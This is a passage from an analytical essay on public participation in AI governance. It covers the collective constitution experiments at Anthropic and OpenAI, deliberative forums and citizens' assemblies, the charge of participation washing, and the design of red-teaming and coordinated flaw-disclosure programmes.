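If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 95% of the larger group but only 50% of the smaller group agrees, the score is 0.475, even though about 79% of all participants agree. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring is stricter because the smaller group can block something that most people want. However, it protects only minorities whose votes are distinctive enough for the software to put them in their own group. If wheelchair users make up 2% of each group, a statement that all of them reject and everyone else accepts still scores 0.96.

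The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that they could compare the two documents fairly. They merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Participants did not decide how many ideas to include or vote on the final wording.

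About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a chatbot should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On most measures they performed about equally well.

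| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings work like chess ratings and come from people who compared two models' responses. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. The paper calls this rating "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters thought safer.

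The models differed most clearly on a test of social bias, which asks questions that the accompanying text does not settle, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large difference for disability. The public's emphasis on impartiality may have made the model more likely to answer that it could not tell, which is the correct response on such a test.

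The same model's answers to opinion-poll questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans, at every point on the political spectrum, than those of the model with Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the neutrality people had asked for made the model's answers less like their own. It still answered some controversial questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

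Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model obeyed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. The experiment therefore shows that a different constitution produces a somewhat different model, but it is weaker evidence that participants got the behaviour they had voted for.

Anthropic used little of the result in its products. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied the models Anthropic announced in March 2024, reports one added principle informed by the public process. The principle instructs Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and Anthropic said it reduced stereotype bias. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023. If about half of the public's 95 ideas were new to Anthropic, the company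 adopted roughly one in 50 of the new ones. Anthropic alone decided which to take, and the paper does not explain why it left out the others.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, describes as an extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways instead of a short list of principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers for their feedback and name several Claude models among the authors. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* quotes Anthropic's hope that "an external community can arise to critique documents like this". Such criticism may improve later versions, but the participants in 2023 had a more direct role than critics of a finished text, because they proposed rules and voted on them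 before any training began.

### OpenAI's four answers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input in future. It reported on a complete exercise that August in *Collective alignment*.

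About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree about the best response, without having to read the Model Spec. One example in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

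Each prompt came with four answers. OpenAI generated three to represent different opinions on how to respond, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and scored a list of things that a good answer might do or avoid. They could also add to the list.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers that both put in the same order, random guessing would have matched 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

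OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data related to human preferences and acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The ranker may have ranked answers as people would even where the Spec's wording did not require that, in which case the 80% figure overstates how far people agreed with the Spec itself.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranker into closer agreement with participants. In the other version, a researcher read participants' preferences and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported the changes. The researcher caught things the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that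 participants would want a model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. The company distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It also said it was less likely to accept changes at the higher levels of the Spec, especially the platform level, so public input had the least influence on the rules that neither users nor developers can override.

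The changes OpenAI adopted included a clarification about political discussion. It did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support from participants. One was to let models write political content tailored to particular audiences, which the company thought could enable individual targeting on a large scale. The other was to allow erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had done more research and product work.

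The first refusal is easy to defend. A participant who ranks four answers sees one person asking for one message, and the danger appears only when a campaign sends a different message to each of a million voters. OpenAI notes that participants judged each case in isolation and did not, for instance, weigh erotica against children's safety. But it could have explained these risks and asked them again. It also did not show them its final proposals, so it could not be sure it had understood what they wanted.

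OpenAI described increasing the legitimacy of its decisions as a key goal, and acknowledged that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy" because people find such parts harder to interpret. That concern is reasonable, but replacing the software with people would have solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI would still have selected the prompts and decided which proposals to accept.

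### Why agreement is weaker than consent

Suppose a man repaints his neighbour's house in five colours while she is away. She likes four of them, so she agrees with 80% of his decisions, but she never gave him permission to make them.

OpenAI's participants were in a similar position. They could rank four answers, but one would come first even if they disliked all four. They could object in written comments, but OpenAI did not ask them whether it should have a rule on the subject or whether someone else should write it. People consent to rules only if they know what the rules are and can refuse them.

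OpenAI deliberately chose prompts on subjects where people were likely to disagree, so agreement about everyday requests may well be higher than 80%. But the results cannot reveal disagreement about anything the organisers left out, as with the fixed list of tasks at DEF CON in 2023.

An average can also hide strong opposition. For example, if participants agreed with the company 90% of the time on eight subjects and 40% of the time on the two they cared most about, the average would be 80%, assuming each subject had the same number of prompts. The company could then report broad agreement even though participants disagreed with it more often than not on those two subjects. These numbers are invented, but the disagreements in OpenAI's exercise did cluster in a few areas.

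OpenAI's follow-up study shows that agreement with a crowd can also hide individual disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues turned the participants' comments and scores from 2025 into checklists for 986 prompts. A full checklist included every usable criterion, and a short one kept up to four popular criteria that did not conflict. They asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher checklist score a little over 60% of the time. But when the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the result matched the checklists' order for about 75% of pairs of answers.

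If 60 out of 100 people prefer one answer to another, a method that always picks the more popular answer agrees with the majority every time but with individuals only 60% of the time. A company could truthfully say that its model matches what the public prefers, even though 40 out of 100 people would have chosen differently.

The short checklists omitted some disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context, but the short checklist contained neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short checklists often reflect the dominant views among participants, and they released the full checklists so that other researchers could study the conflicts.

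The researchers also used the checklists to score several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which generally met about two of the four criteria on a short checklist. They stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a higher score is not always better. The checklists can therefore show how far a model is from what the participants wanted, but they do not commit OpenAI to closing the gap.

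OpenAI had promised to include the adopted changes in its next release of the Model Spec, and has since revised the document extensively. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also adjusted some defaults and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in collective alignment, its name for this kind of public input. But each revision makes it harder for a participant from 2025 to find out what happened to her suggestion, unless OpenAI keeps a public record linking suggestions to clauses.

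### Six companies and 503 people

At the Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed questions about AI agents with one another, an opportunity that OpenAI's exercise had not offered. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

The forum used Deliberative Polling. Organisers of such polls usually survey a representative sample, give participants balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Any difference between the two surveys suggests how opinion might change if everyone had the same opportunity. The forum's participants met on an online platform that used AI to assist the discussions. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *People Shaping AI* that academics and civil society groups, including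 the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. During the discussions, they became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, people liked the idea of agents that adapt to their culture but wanted the agent to ask about their preferences instead of guessing from their location or language.

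The announcement omits how many people changed their minds and by how much, although measuring such changes is the main reason for using the method. If support for medical agents with safeguards had risen from 30% to 60%, a company would learn that explanation matters a great deal. If it had risen from 58% to 60%, the company could have learned nearly as much from an ordinary survey for less money.

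It is also unclear what the companies did with the results. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the findings as important for understanding the public's perspective but does not name a product that changed because of them. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. A company can easily welcome advice that supports what it already plans to do. If one of the six now requires its agents to get approval before a payment, only a record of the decision could show whether the reason was the forum or, say, its lawyers' concerns about refunds.

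The forum had no agreed procedure for turning participants' opinions into rules, and each company was free to ignore those opinions. But the six companies could share the cost, and an outside university ran the discussions, so no company could drop an inconvenient question without the others noticing. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more companies would join another forum in 2026.

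### Assemblies that companies did not run

In the same month, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, and 734 answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. A weighted lottery, which also took political views into account, picked 40 who resembled the region's population as closely as possible in age, sex and education.

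On the first weekend, the members heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, then listed the issues that mattered most to them. On the second, they reduced the list to five issues and drafted proposals in groups. They debated the proposals together and settled some differences by vote. The organisers edited the text on a large screen so that the members could check that the wording matched what they had decided. OpenAI's participants had no comparable chance to check the final proposals.

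The assembly's 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In their own exercises, AI companies have asked the public how a model or an agent should behave, but not about measures like these. The questionnaire also asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI; 6% of respondents chose technology companies, 31% chose the Swiss government, and 27% did not know.

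Independence from AI companies doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly and funded it together with a foundation, and an EPFL professor gave the introductory talk. One proposal was long-term public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. Participants also viewed AI more favourably by the end. None of this shows that the organisers steered the discussion, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, people would be suspicious if a company such as Microsoft organised an assembly that recommended giving it more money.

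The assembly had no binding powers, and its proposals are "intended to inform" academic, institutional and political debate. Swiss citizens have much more power outside the assembly, where 100,000 of them can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by signing a petition. The 40 members could start such a petition, but would need as many signatures as anyone else.

California's exercise had closer ties to people with the power to make rules. In May 2026 the state opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident and asked them about AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. One participant suggested testing models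 for bias before release.

California can turn a suggestion like that into a law that would bind companies. But the governor's office says only that the recommendations will help guide policy, so the state is as free to ignore them as a company would be. Californians can vote their government out, though, while most OpenAI users have no vote on who runs the company.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity, is independent of both AI companies and national governments, and could slow the development of dangerous AI. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Independence would stop a company or government from controlling an assembly's agenda, but nobody would be obliged to carry out the assembly's decisions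 unless governments agreed in advance to do so.

### The charge that companies are buying approval

Critics use the term "participation washing" for exercises that make a company look democratic while it keeps all the power. On this view, a company benefits as soon as it announces that it has listened to the public, whatever it does afterwards. Participants give their time and opinions and often improve the product, but they cannot stop the company from doing what it already planned.

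The best direct evidence is *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked in AI companies and three were experts on participation. *Going public* concludes that the companies' piecemeal approach to participation gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

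One employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described how colleagues could use a consultation as cover: "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Other interviewees said that participation was expensive, few employees had the skills for it, and nobody was clearly responsible for it. Supporters often had to justify it to colleagues as a way to increase revenue. Companies also had little reason to publish what they had learned, partly because they might regard their methods as intellectual property.

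These interviews are good evidence that such things happen, but they don't show how often. Both damaging remarks came from one person. Groves and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts or for their interest in the subject, and such people may be unusually frustrated by their employers' lack of interest. The interviews also took place before any of the company experiments described here, so they can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI behaved the same way.

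Groves and colleagues place the methods their interviewees mentioned on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They put surveys near the bottom and deliberative methods, such as citizens' juries, near the top. But a method's usual place on the ladder doesn't reliably show how much power its participants have. The Industry-Wide Forum used a deliberative method and named no product that changed, while Anthropic's online vote, which involved little discussion, led to a new principle in Claude's constitution. A survey would give people more power than either if a company had promised to follow the result.

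The strongest reply to the critics is that public advice can change a product even if the company doesn't have to follow it. OpenAI points out that a model's defaults are powerful. Most people never write special instructions for a chatbot, so a small change to its default behaviour can affect far more people than a law in a small country. If public advice makes a chatbot easier for blind people to use, they benefit even if the company also wanted to improve its image.

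The published record also counts somewhat against the charge. OpenAI announced that it had rejected popular proposals. Both OpenAI and the researchers on Anthropic's experiment released participants' answers so that others could check their conclusions, although outsiders can also use such data to criticise the companies. A company that only wanted to look good would have little reason to do either. But the companies chose what to publish, and participants who thought a refusal unreasonable had no independent body to appeal to.

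A harder test is whether a company ever adopts something it did not already want, and none of the documented changes clearly passes. OpenAI defines a clarification as a change that makes explicit what the Spec already intended. Anthropic's disability principle was a real addition, but the company gave up little by adopting it, and it coincided with a fall in measured bias. OpenAI's two refusals concerned more difficult subjects, on which it kept its own view.

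The disability principle is the best-documented success of these experiments, and it looks much like the discovery of a flaw. Anthropic's constitution already discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility, and members of the public supplied one. A suggestion from a single blind tester would have been just as good a reason to add the principle. Anthropic needed 1,002 people and a vote only if it wanted to say that the public had asked for the change.

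## Designing for one goal or for both

An organiser who wants suggestions for improving a chatbot would plan a very different event from an organiser who wants to say that the public chose the chatbot's rules. The table shows what each goal calls for.

| Design choice | To find flaws | To gain legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People whose skill or experience makes a discovery likely, plus an open call for surprises | A lottery balanced to match the population, with a hearing for those most affected |
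| Task | Make the system fail and record how | Discuss what the system should do and what counts as harm |
| Incentives | A bonus for each new serious flaw | An equal fee that covers lost wages, travel and childcare |
| Judge | Somebody who can reproduce the failure and knows the system, usually the vendor | Somebody independent of the vendor |
| Publication | Details only after the repair | A prompt and full record, including disagreements |
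| Duty to respond | Tell the tester whether the report was valid, then repair the flaw | Answer every recommendation in public, with reasons |
| Measure of success | New serious flaws per unit of cost; share fixed | Share of recommendations answered with reasons; who was missing; fairness in the eyes of people who did not attend |

Some differences between the two goals, finding flaws and building legitimacy, are easy to reconcile. A developer can thank a tester for her report and also explain in public why it turned down a panel's advice. The goals conflict over prizes, repeat testers, secrecy and judges.

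### Prizes and deliberation

Testers competing for a prize have good reason to keep a successful trick secret until the contest ends, whereas deliberation depends on people sharing what they know. Prizes can also narrow the range of harms people test for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which reviewed six exercises, found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that were harder to produce could go untested. The $50 bounties at DEF CON in 2024 rewarded this kind of repetition.

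Counting only harmful outputs as success can also be hard on the testers. Kim and colleagues linked this measure of success to the emotional strain on their Korean participants.

Organisers could pay everyone the same fee and add a bonus only for a serious flaw that nobody has reported before. This removes the reward for repetition, but testers would still hide their tricks while a bonus was available. Any discussion should therefore come before or after the contest. A citizens' panel should have no bonuses, because a prize for the most persuasive member would attract advocates.

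### Repeat testers and newcomers

Testers improve with practice, as the security engineer did at DEF CON in 2024. Some other participants submitted arguments that didn't match their own data, and McGregor and colleagues want future online events to have a reputation system like that of Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform that filters submissions by the sender's track record. This would save the judges time, but a newcomer has no track record and may be the only tester who speaks Khmer. Organisers can use reputation to decide whose reports to read first, as long as they also read the others.

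A panel chosen by lottery needs rotation instead. The lottery gives people a fair chance of a seat only if seats become free, and someone who serves for years stops being an ordinary citizen. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien write in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people outside a mini-public support it and its conclusions when they see its members as people like themselves. They are less likely to see a long-serving member that way.

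An organiser who runs both a testing programme and a panel can keep good testers while replacing every panellist. The testing programme might still reserve a third of its places for newcomers and compare how many previously unreported flaws each group finds. Newcomers should get more places if they keep finding flaws that veterans miss.

### Serious flaws and the public record

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to prepare a poison. Publishing the prompt immediately would help poisoners, but if the developer never publishes it, outsiders can't check that the developer has fixed the flaw. The standard practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the two publish later.

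CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, describes the procedure in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. Ideally, the finder reports the flaw privately, and the vendor checks it, acknowledges it quickly and says when a repair will be ready. The finder may test the repair before release. Both sides then publish on an agreed day, so that users learn about the problem and the fix at the same time. If a vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC plans to publish anyway, 45 days after it first tried to make contact. Without such a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

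An older name for the practice is "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects the word "responsible" as too vague, because it leads people to argue about who is behaving well instead of solving the problem.

Deadlines for disclosing flaws vary. When Anthropic finds a flaw in other people's software, it aims to share the details as soon as a fix is out, or after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites researchers who gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing an attack on ChatGPT.

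AI makes coordination harder. A software bug usually has a definite repair, but fixing an AI flaw may require retraining the model or redefining its purpose. Cattell and colleagues add that users often can't tell which version they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce the original failure once the developer has changed the model. The same trick may also work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a finder has to write to each one. Their reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure, but only three let reporters stay anonymous.

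Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields that can send one report to many recipients. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which exposed some confusing wording. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Organisers can protect confidentiality and still keep an open record by publishing in two steps. They can announce a serious flaw as soon as it is reported, giving the date, a rough severity and a repair deadline, and release the prompt later. Anyone can then count the overdue repairs. A fixed date would also make it harder to withhold results, as officials reportedly did with the 2024 CAMLIS exercise. A few prompts may have to stay confidential for longer because they still work on other models, and an independent examiner should see those.

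### Who hears an appeal

Cattell and colleagues propose a compromise between vendor judging and independent judging. The vendor first checks whether the sample outputs support the report, then whether the behaviour violates the model's stated intent and scope. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the tester can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.

The adjudicators can also examine evidence that the vendor can't publish. Suppose a tester sends 200 invented CVs through a hiring tool and reports that it rejects more women than men. The vendor replies that its records of 50,000 real applicants show no difference, but it can't release them. An adjudicator could examine the records in confidence, whereas in an ordinary dispute the public would have to guess who was right.

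This leaves the deeper problem that the vendor writes the model card. Cattell and colleagues therefore suggest a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose falls within the model's scope even if the vendor never intended it. A company whose chatbot gave legal advice to millions could not dismiss complaints that it invented laws by pointing to a disclaimer. Cattell and colleagues do not specify the threshold, and a vendor that sets it alone could choose one its model never reaches.

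AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* described the process as mostly untested before the 2024 event at DEF CON. Parts of it were tried there, but the vendor's own panel made most of the decisions, so the event is weak evidence of how well independent adjudicators would perform.

### Measuring discovery

Organisers of a search for flaws should report how many new serious flaws it found per unit of cost. Suppose one event costs $100,000 and produces 400 accepted reports, including 10 new serious flaws, while another costs $60,000 and produces 50 reports, including 12. The first would be easier to publicise, but each new serious flaw cost $10,000 to find, compared with $5,000 at the second.

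The measure depends on an honest definition of "new". A developer embarrassed by a report can say that it already knew about the flaw. To prevent this, the developer could give an outsider a sealed list of known flaws before the event. The organisers also need to publish their costs. In the exercises that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed, organisers usually published the costs of crowdworkers but not of subject experts.

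When testers find fewer flaws, the model may have improved or the testers may have got worse. Organisers can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are the same, the second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the total is 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

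The share of flaws fixed is also as important as the number found, because finding a flaw does little good until somebody repairs it. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that the security firm VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public list of software flaws found by AI, and that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the current rate of repair.

A developer can raise that share by accepting only reports that are easy to deal with, so reports accepted on appeal should count too. Cattell and colleagues want periodic rechecks because a repaired flaw can return in the next version of a model.

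### Measuring legitimacy

No single number can measure legitimacy, but the share of recommendations answered with reasons shows whether the responsible body has accounted for its decision. A company that rejected every recommendation and explained each refusal would rightly score 100%, because the measure is not meant to reward obedience. Someone independent has to decide what counts as a reason, or replies like "we have noted this suggestion" will be counted. Participants value such feedback. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, some were troubled that they couldn't tell whether others had seen their contributions.

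Organisers should also publish who was missing. For the Lausanne assembly, only 2.5% of the people invited were willing and able to attend all four days. Figures for each stage, broken down by traits such as age, education and attitude to AI, would let outsiders see which groups dropped out and when.

Researchers should measure perceived fairness by surveying people who did not attend, because those who did have spent days being listened to. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) surveyed only participants. Its survey compared two ways of turning public input into guidance for AI, but did not cover whether the researchers had consulted the right group or what the wider public thought of the resulting models. A better survey would describe the participation process to a random half of respondents, and a decision the developer made alone to the other half. It should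 take place after the developer has responded to the panel's advice, because rejecting that advice can backfire, as it did in the Flemish experiment.

### A ledger for promises

Organisers who promise repairs and reasons need a way to track them. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a participation ledger, a record that links what participants said to what the developer changed and to a repeatable test.

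Mushkani gives an invented example. At a consultation about a waterfront promenade, residents notice that an image generator leaves out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records the prompt, the residents' reasoning and the terms on which they allow its use. The developers change the system so its images include ramps and unbroken paths. They link this change to a test with a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants defined. The current version passes, but a later one fails. The facilitator issues a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation until the developers repair the fault. The people who contributed to the test earn a "participation credit", which an organisation can convert into pay.

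The repeatable test is the most useful part because it can run on every new version, even if the staff who read the panel's report leave the company. The test would also help a participant in OpenAI's 2025 exercise find out what became of her suggestion.

So far, Mushkani has shown only that sample entries fit the ledger's data format and that existing projects leave out much of what it requires. The second finding comes from public documents from four urban AI projects, and Mushkani co-wrote papers on three of them. Of the four, three described their recruitment in enough detail, one stated its terms of payment, and none fully connected contributions to particular changes. This does not show that a ledger would fill these gaps in the records or give participants more influence, and Mushkani reports no use of one in a working system.

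Mushkani also lists ways to abuse the voucher system. A developer could record only the contributions that suit it, and people could submit trivial tests to collect credits. A voucher can't stop anything unless the organisation has agreed to be bound by it. Some concerns don't fit the format, such as a parent's objection to any use of chatbots in school discipline.

### Pay, consent and data

The community college student who suspected that companies were at public events to harvest data had a point. A developer can train and test its models for years on the prompts that testers write. One exercise in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. Companies may well be interested in participants' opinions too, but that doesn't entitle them to the data for free.

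Paying participants need not be expensive. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question AI systems about their identity, paid at least £12 an hour. At £12 an hour, a 50-minute session for each of the 2,244 people at DEF CON in 2023 would have cost £22,440.

Participants in the same study learned that a small number of researchers would see the raw data and that the data would be stored for three years after publication. The researchers also asked for permission to let a British government department reuse an anonymised version. The consent form ended with a single box for agreeing to take part. Organisers could improve on this by adding a separate box for reuse, so that people can refuse it and still participate.

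They should also distinguish between uses. Under Mushkani's proposal, a community group could let a developer test models with its prompts but not train on them, and those terms would stay attached to the prompts. People need this choice beforehand, because it is difficult to remove one person's contribution from a model already trained on it. Recording these terms creates a privacy risk, though, since a ledger that can prove who contributed what can also expose a participant who criticised her employer. Mushkani suggests pseudonyms and restricted access.

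Kim and colleagues want organisers to describe both the risks and the rewards when they recruit people for work that can be distressing. They contrast this with treating red-teaming as "data extraction from disposable subjects".

Individual consent does not cover everyone whose information may come up. A tester who describes her brother's illness to a chatbot has consented only for herself. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which people chosen by lot decide how data may be used on behalf of everyone affected. This would take account of people like the brother, although Lafont's objection to binding mini-publics also applies.

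### A combined programme

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers parents' questions about sick children, and wants both to find the chatbot's flaws and to justify its rules. The programme below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

It begins with 60 adults chosen by lot, who spend two weekends with doctors, parents and the company's engineers. They set harm thresholds, which specify which failures count and how often each may occur. At most one answer in 10,000 about medicine may give a dangerous dose, and at most one answer in 50 may be condescending. Companies don't always ask the public such questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' safety policies, gave one company 0% for consultation because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators which risks were acceptable.

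The panel's thresholds are advice, which the company can reject if it gives reasons. The political scientist André Bächtiger helped run experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland that asked people to compare differently designed mini-publics. In all three countries, people were very reluctant to give such bodies real power and wanted extra safeguards, such as a large panel or a large majority. The panel therefore needs a two-thirds vote to set a threshold.

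Next, the company recruits 40 testers, including pharmacists, children's nurses, parents of chronically ill children, speakers of minority languages and experienced red-teamers. In four weeks they send in 600 reports describing 150 different flaws. The engineers can't reproduce 20 of these flaws. Another 90 are answers that contradict a standard medical reference, so nobody needs to vote on them. The remaining 40 are disputed, including an answer that tells a frightened father to calm down, which some testers find sensible and others insulting. To estimate how common the flaws are, the company also checks the answers to a random sample of parents' ordinary questions against the thresholds.

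A separate probability sample of 1,000 adults then rates the 40 disputed outputs. Each person rates eight, so each output gets 200 ratings, with a margin of error of about seven points. The panel decided beforehand that an output is unacceptable if at least 40% of its raters object to it, and 25 outputs reach that level. With the 90 medical errors, this makes 115 accepted findings.

The company has 60 days to respond publicly to every finding and threshold. It must report a repair, give a date for one, or explain why it won't make one. Dangerous prompts stay confidential until the repair is made, and each accepted finding becomes a test recorded in a ledger.

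The programme could fail at any of these stages. The panel might set a threshold that is too strict to verify. Even if a check of 30,000 random answers about medicine found no dangerous dose, it would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 10,000. The raters might leave a dispute unsettled. If 38% object to an output, the margin of error runs from 31% to 45%, which includes the 40% line. Most raters might also miss a problem that a minority sees, and outvote them. A group making up 2% of the population would supply about four of the 200 raters, so its objections alone could never reach 40%. The organisers would need to read the raters' reasons and recruit extra raters from groups that the outputs concern.

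Another weakness is that the company may have replaced the model before it has to answer. The ledger's tests would help, since the company could run them on the new version. The company might also dispute every finding it dislikes, which would overload the raters, so an outside body should decide which disputes are genuine. That body should also run the lottery. If the company already expects to reject most of the thresholds, it would do better not to convene the panel, given the Flemish result.

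### Or two separate events

The alternative is to run the two kinds of event separately. The company would pay for reports of flaws all year, and a public body would occasionally hold an assembly on whether and how health services should use chatbots.

Separate events are cheaper and easier to judge. Suppose 45 of the 115 findings in the combined programme were new and serious. If the search for flaws cost £180,000, the company paid £4,000 for each of the 45. If the whole programme cost £450,000 and is judged by the same findings, each appears to cost £10,000, and a finance director might cancel the panel for failing to find flaws, even though that was never its purpose. An independent assembly can also conclude that parents should be able to speak to a nurse instead of a chatbot, whereas a panel that a company convenes to set thresholds for its chatbot has more or less accepted that there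 will be one. Separating the events would also make it harder for the company to present a large turnout of hackers as a sign of public approval.

The combined programme uses different people at each stage, which partly answers Evans and Plows's objection to pursuing both aims in one forum. However, the stages still depend on the same sponsor and timetable.

Separating the testers from the assembly also has drawbacks. The testers search only for harms that the company has defined, and the assembly discusses chatbots without having seen how this one fails. The organisers can fix much of this by sharing documents between the two groups. The assembly can read the testers' findings as evidence, and the next group of testers can start from the assembly's list of harms.

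Two separate events that exchange results in this way seem better for most developers. A contest to extract a hidden password produces no disputes about harm, so a panel and 1,000 raters would add expense without any benefit. The full programme makes more sense when many findings are disputed, people can't easily avoid the system, and a regulator or a contract can compel the developer to answer. A chatbot that a national health service made the first point of contact for parents would probably meet these conditions.
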